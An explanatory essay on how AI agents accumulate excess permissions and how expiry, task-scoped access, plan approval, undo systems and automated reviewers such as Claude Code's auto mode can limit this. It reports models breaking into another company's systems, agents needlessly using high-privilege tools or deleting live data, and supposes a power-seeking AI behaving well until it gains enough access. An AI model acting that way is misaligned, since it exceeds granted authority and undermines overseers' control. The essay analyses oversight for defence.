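If an agent gains two permissions a week, each permission has a 1 in 10,000 chance (λ) of causing an accident in a given week, and people remove half of all permissions after each accident, the agent ends up with around 200 permissions and has an accident about once a year. If a new model is four times safer per permission, the agent ends up with around 400 permissions and has an accident about every two years.

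So accidents limit drift, but they let the best-behaved agents accumulate the most access. That is reasonable if those agents are safer at every level of access, but dangerous if a system behaves well only until it has enough access, as Christiano expects an influence-seeking system to do. He adds that if people handle every small failure successfully, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response.

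Liability can also correct the wrong thing. Rasmussen observes that after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. If a company dismisses that person, it removes one trigger but leaves the pressures in place, and Rasmussen would expect another trigger to set off a similar accident later.

Public concern has had mixed effects so far. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, during METR's review, which found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Much therefore depends on whether companies correct themselves when the harm is less obvious than an attack on another business.

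### The 2026 breakouts as evidence

The attack on Hugging Face involved a serious loss of control, but it was not a result of drift, because the models took access to another company's systems. Hugging Face had not granted that access for convenience and then forgotten about it, and no tired employee there had approved a request for it.

Drift could still have played a part on OpenAI's side. The breakout alone isn't enough to tell, so investigators would need to trace how the models got the permissions they started with. The attack would be partly a case of drift if someone had opened a network connection for an earlier test and never closed it, or if staff had stopped reading the alerts, but not if the models found a technical flaw in a barrier that people had built and maintained with care.

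Breakouts are also more likely to be discovered than drift, because the victim has a reason to investigate and complain. An agent that has gradually acquired too much access may work for years without harming anyone, so nobody reports it. Counting breakouts would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much authority agents have gained through drift. The attack is more informative about how models behave, since it shows that some will get into systems nobody gave them access to.

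### What drift could add to an AI system's position

If an AI system did have aims that conflicted with those of the people using it, drift could make it much easier for the system to gain power. It might already have working credentials for important systems, so it would have fewer security barriers to get past. Its actions would look legitimate in the logs. People might be slow to object because they had stopped reading its requests, and reluctant to shut it down because their work depended on it.

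Drift can widen an AI system's permissions, but it wouldn't supply the system's aims or abilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) examines a version of the worry that starts from systems with two properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. An administrator who adds a role to an account creates neither property. For example, a model that can't plan an attack on a bank doesn't learn how to when it is given the bank's passwords.

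Drift also would not coordinate the agents. Thousands of copies with too much access would each continue with their own tasks unless they had a common aim and could either communicate or predict what the others would do. A human attacker could supply an aim by taking control of one agent, and drift would then have added to the attacker's power.

Training might be an exception. Mitchell and colleagues fear that careless approvals could teach models to present their plans in ways that discourage questions. If that happened, drift would change how models behave as well as what they can access. This would not amount to teaching them to seek power, but it would make a model that did seek power harder to recognise.

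Without such a model, an agent with far too much access is mainly a source of expensive mistakes and a target for thieves. The support agent might send thousands of wrong refunds before anyone noticed, but it would not try to get its role back when someone deleted it.

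## What slows or reverses the drift

Deleting the support agent's surplus roles would reverse the drift only temporarily if people kept adding roles and skimming requests. A lasting remedy has to change either what happens to a permission when nobody acts or what the manager has to read.

### Access that expires

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Expiry also makes mistakes easier to notice. Nobody reports leftover access, but if a permission expires while the agent still needs it, a call fails and someone in support complains the same day.

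In the earlier growth model, people grant two permissions and withdraw 1% of the total each week, and the agent ends up with 200. If every permission instead expired after exactly 13 weeks, the agent would hold only those granted in the last 13 weeks, or 2 × 13 = 26. It would still need only eight, but that is 31% of the total instead of 4%.

The figure of 26 is based on two grants a week, including renewals. If people grant two new permissions a week and also renew a fraction *a* of those that expire, the average permission lasts 1/(1 − *a*) terms, and the agent ends up with 26/(1 − *a*) permissions.

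| Share of expiring permissions renewed | Permissions held in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 87% | 200 |
| 97% | 867 |
| 100% | no limit |

At an 87% renewal rate, the agent is back to 200 permissions, as many as if none had an expiry date. If administrators approved renewals as readily as Claude Code users approve prompts (97%), the agent would have far more. With automatic renewal (last row), the total grows by two a week forever, even though every permission nominally has an expiry date.

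Companies have a strong reason to automate renewals. If people renew half of the permissions, each agent holds 52, and four of them expire every week. A company with 100 such agents has to make 400 renewal decisions a week, and whoever makes them will probably start to skim. The company could reduce that number by letting unused permissions lapse and asking people only about those the agent used in the last term. A job that runs once a year, such as preparing the annual accounts, would then fail each time because its permissions had lapsed, but that may be acceptable.

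### Access issued for one task

Even a 13-week permission outlasts most tasks. With just-in-time access, the agent gets a permission when a task requires it and loses it afterwards. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could change an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work, and the agent can't misuse credentials it never receives, however capable it is.

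*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version that decides on each proposed action separately. Before the system issues any authority, it checks who delegated the task, whether the operation is in scope, whether the inputs satisfy the company's policy, whether the timing is right, and where the request came from. The agent needs a credential to request others, so it starts with one that only proves its identity.

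Time limits alone do little to restrict a busy agent. Suppose the support agent handles 400 refunds a day around the clock and holds a refund permission for five minutes each time. That is 2,000 minutes of permission in a 1,440-minute day, so on average more than one permission is active at any moment. To be much safer than standing access, each permission would also have to specify the order and the amount.

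The difficulty is working out which permissions a task needs. "Sort out this customer's complaint" might require a refund, a change to the customer's record, or both. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent's needs can also change as it discovers new steps. If the software grants too little, the agent has to stop and ask for more, which adds approval prompts. If the software grants extra permissions to avoid this, the agent again has more access than it needs until the task ends. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, systems also lack a widely adopted way to describe the purpose a person approved in a form that the target service can enforce.

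*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for just-in-time access in high-stakes fields, such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, with a person's approval where appropriate. Those fields seem a sensible place to start, because the effort of defining each task precisely is easier to justify where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Removing rights that nobody uses

Software can also use the logs to find surplus permissions. In the example, the agent needs each permission for four weeks. If the software removes any permission the agent has not used for 13 weeks, each one lasts 17 weeks and the total settles at 34. That is slightly worse than strict expiry, but nobody has to decide on renewals.

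The weakness is that logs record when an agent uses a privilege, but not whether it needed to. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, several models used high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would have been enough. Each such use would restart the 13-week clock, so an agent that needlessly used its administrator rights once a quarter would keep them indefinitely, and the log would make them look necessary.

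### Fewer prompts and whole plans

None of this helps the manager with 400 refund requests. She could read more carefully if she received fewer, and in Turan's model, extra requests beyond a certain point let more danger through.

Coding agents differ greatly in how often they prompt the user. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 routine file tasks and counted how often each needed the user to act. The average per task was 0.4 for OpenAI's Codex, 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. Codex needs few approvals because it first runs each command in a sandbox, which limits the files the command can reach, and prompts the user only if the command has to run outside the sandbox.

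A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and it can block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox push users to switch it off.

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people approve a whole plan. Suppose a shipping error affects 140 customers and the agent proposes to refund all of them, for a total of $9,000. A manager can make one decision instead of 140. If there is a 1% chance that the list is wrong and the whole sum would be lost, the expected loss is $90. At $30 an hour for the manager's time, that justifies up to three hours of checking. Split across 140 separate prompts, three hours would allow about 77 seconds each, which is hardly enough to look into the shipping error.

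Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, though this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. A plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an instruction dropped out of the agent's context when the software shortened a long session. A limit set in the plan could disappear in the same way, so separate software has to compare each action with the plan.

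Plans can also be vague. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) without saying whether Claude may overwrite the project's history. Someone who approved a plan containing that line might find out only afterwards that Claude had overwritten the history.

### Prompts that state the consequence

A prompt can also tell the reviewer what an action would lead to. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a design for such prompts, which they tested on the 80 volunteers described earlier. Monitoring software prepares each prompt in three steps:

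1. It records what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account.
2. It tracks where each file came from. If the agent builds a file from several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them.
3. Before an important action, it works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's limits. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

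The prompt repeats the user's original limits word for word, shows the exact action, and states its effect in a sentence or two. In the invoice example, the reviewer learns that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data and would now send it to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one. She can open the records behind each statement to check it.

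The volunteers approved far fewer malicious actions with the new prompt than with a short description, but mostly because it gave them more facts. Compared with a plain log of the same facts, the new prompt reduced these approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 malicious actions with either the new prompt or the log.

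Better prompts also take more effort to answer. Volunteers rated them considerably more demanding than the short description (43 against 27 on a standard workload scale). At the volunteers' median of 33 seconds per decision, 400 requests would take the manager nearly four hours. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were malicious, and she might not keep up that effort if only one in 1,000 were.

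She would also depend on the monitor. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. If it missed a violation, the prompt could falsely reassure her. When the monitor received only part of the records, it detected about 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% when it received all of them.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. In 120 malicious runs with each of two AI models, blocking cut the number in which the agent did something harmful from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. With blocking on, the agents carried out about one in ten of the harmful actions they proposed, while volunteers shown the best prompt approved about one in four. The comparison is rough because the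 scenarios differed, but the monitor may well stop harmful actions more reliably than the people it was built to inform. Hossain and colleagues suggest that it should block the actions it can recognise as harmful and send people the "unknown" cases.

### Staging and undo

A person needs to review less before an action if she can reverse it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them. The agent sees the changed files, but the user's own files stay unchanged. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can restore an earlier version if something looks wrong.

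To test it, they wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one command meant to tidy the code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. With YoloFS, it found and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them before committing. On the 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the number of times the user had to act from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate.

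A person still matters in the three remaining cases. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude detected the deletion but treated it as normal behaviour. A user might catch it by reading the final list of changes, or might commit everything unread. Zhong and colleagues didn't test which would happen, because a program played the user and always chose "allow". The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the lists were short. A day's work on a large project could change hundreds of files, and reviewing them all at the end could be as tiring as approving each command.

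Undoing an agent's actions doesn't help once information has leaked. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo the agent's reading of a password, so it prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. It also covers only files, so emails and payments need a separate delay. The support agent's company could hold all refunds until five o'clock and let the manager cancel any of them before then. This would give her hours to notice a fraud, but customers would wait longer for their refunds.

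### The automated reviewer in Claude Code

An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, doesn't get approval fatigue. It also compares each action with what the user asked for, so leftover permissions do less harm, although they stay in place.

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to Anthropic, actions that only read information run immediately, as do those covered by a narrow allow-rule. Edits to project files also run, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

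The second stage makes auto mode less disruptive but also less strict. On 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

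When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or checks with the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and approval fatigue could return with it. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Five in six blocks would be false alarms, and a user who often had to review them might learn to approve blocked actions without checking.

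#### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said the mode was less risky than skipping all prompts but still carried some risk, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as a configuration for health data.

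#### What Anthropic measured

In the test with the swapped command, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers refused 13.6%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused only six of those it allowed. Testers like these would add almost nothing as a second check, because if Anthropic had required both the tester and auto mode to approve each command, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 under auto mode alone.

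In a weaker test, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

These percentages describe flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then about six of every 10,000 manual sessions would be harmful, compared with seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

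Outside firms also attacked auto mode in tests arranged with Anthropic, and most of their attempts failed.

#### The remaining 11%

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its security. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and apparently nobody else has repeated the comparison with human testers.

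The testers let 86% of dangerous commands through, compared with 11% for auto mode, so an agent in auto mode would have to propose almost eight times as many to do as much damage. That is a large margin, even if people give agents longer and riskier tasks once the approval prompts are gone. But a developer who reads every command may do better than auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

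Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This works well alongside automated review, because if the support agent can only read tickets, it can't pay a fraudster even when the review fails to block the payment.

### Who holds the power to approve

Auto mode gives a model a power that a person used to have. Unlike the drift described so far, this was an open decision, which Anthropic announced and explained a week ahead. Individual users had less say, since those who had never chosen a mode got the new one automatically, with a notice in the product. Customers on the Enterprise plan had longer to consider it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

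Auto mode is arguably safer for users who were approving every prompt unread. Their agents already had authority in practice, and auto mode moves it to a second model that sometimes blocks commands. The gain is larger for people who had been bypassing prompts altogether, since nothing was checking their agents' commands.

The case against auto mode is that people may become unable to take back the authority they gave it. Anthropic describes one customer whose research agents work overnight and another that made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If either went back to manual approval, its staff would face many approval prompts with little recent practice at judging them, and the first company's overnight work would stop. Each process built on auto mode makes going back harder, as with the finance agent.

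The agent and its reviewer also both come from Anthropic and may share blind spots. If Claude misreads a request as permission to delete something, a reviewer built on a similar model could misread it the same way. Anthropic found that this type of mistake caused most of the misses it examined. A company can customise the rules on what to block, but Anthropic writes one set of instructions for everyone on how to interpret a user's consent.

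The case for auto mode is stronger for routine coding by people who would otherwise approve requests without reading them, because they are already inattentive and the gap in the test is large. Dependence is mostly a worry for later, when fewer people can tell whether the reviewer works. A company can reduce that risk by regularly planting dangerous commands to test the reviewer, having people check some of its decisions, and keeping the agent's permissions narrow enough that a miss does limited damage.

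### What official bodies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving agents only low-risk tasks and expanding their access in phases, which would avoid much of the problem. They also want people to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For automated review, they suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions would also need a person's approval.

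Whether auto mode meets this standard is debatable. Anthropic and its customers write the rules, but a model applies them to each action and so determines in practice which actions a person sees. Many companies also use coding agents on software their business depends on, and that work is hard to call low-risk.

Experts from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries took a less restrictive view after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that approving actions one by one is already becoming difficult, and that people can't approve every step as agents take on longer tasks. They recommended combining approval at set points, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. They would also give more freedom to agents that prove reliable.

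That last idea requires a good measure of reliability, which a long record of unread approvals doesn't provide. The manager could instead check a random sample of refunds thoroughly. If she finds no mistakes in n refunds, she can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. If each check costs 50 cents, checking an $80 refund stops being worthwhile once fewer than one in 160 is wrong, and she would need about 480 clean checks to be confident of that. For a code deployment that could cause a $50,000 outage, she would need about 300,000 clean checks, even if each still took only a minute. An agent can therefore show within weeks that it is reliable enough to make small, frequent decisions alone, but it may never make enough large ones to show the same for those.
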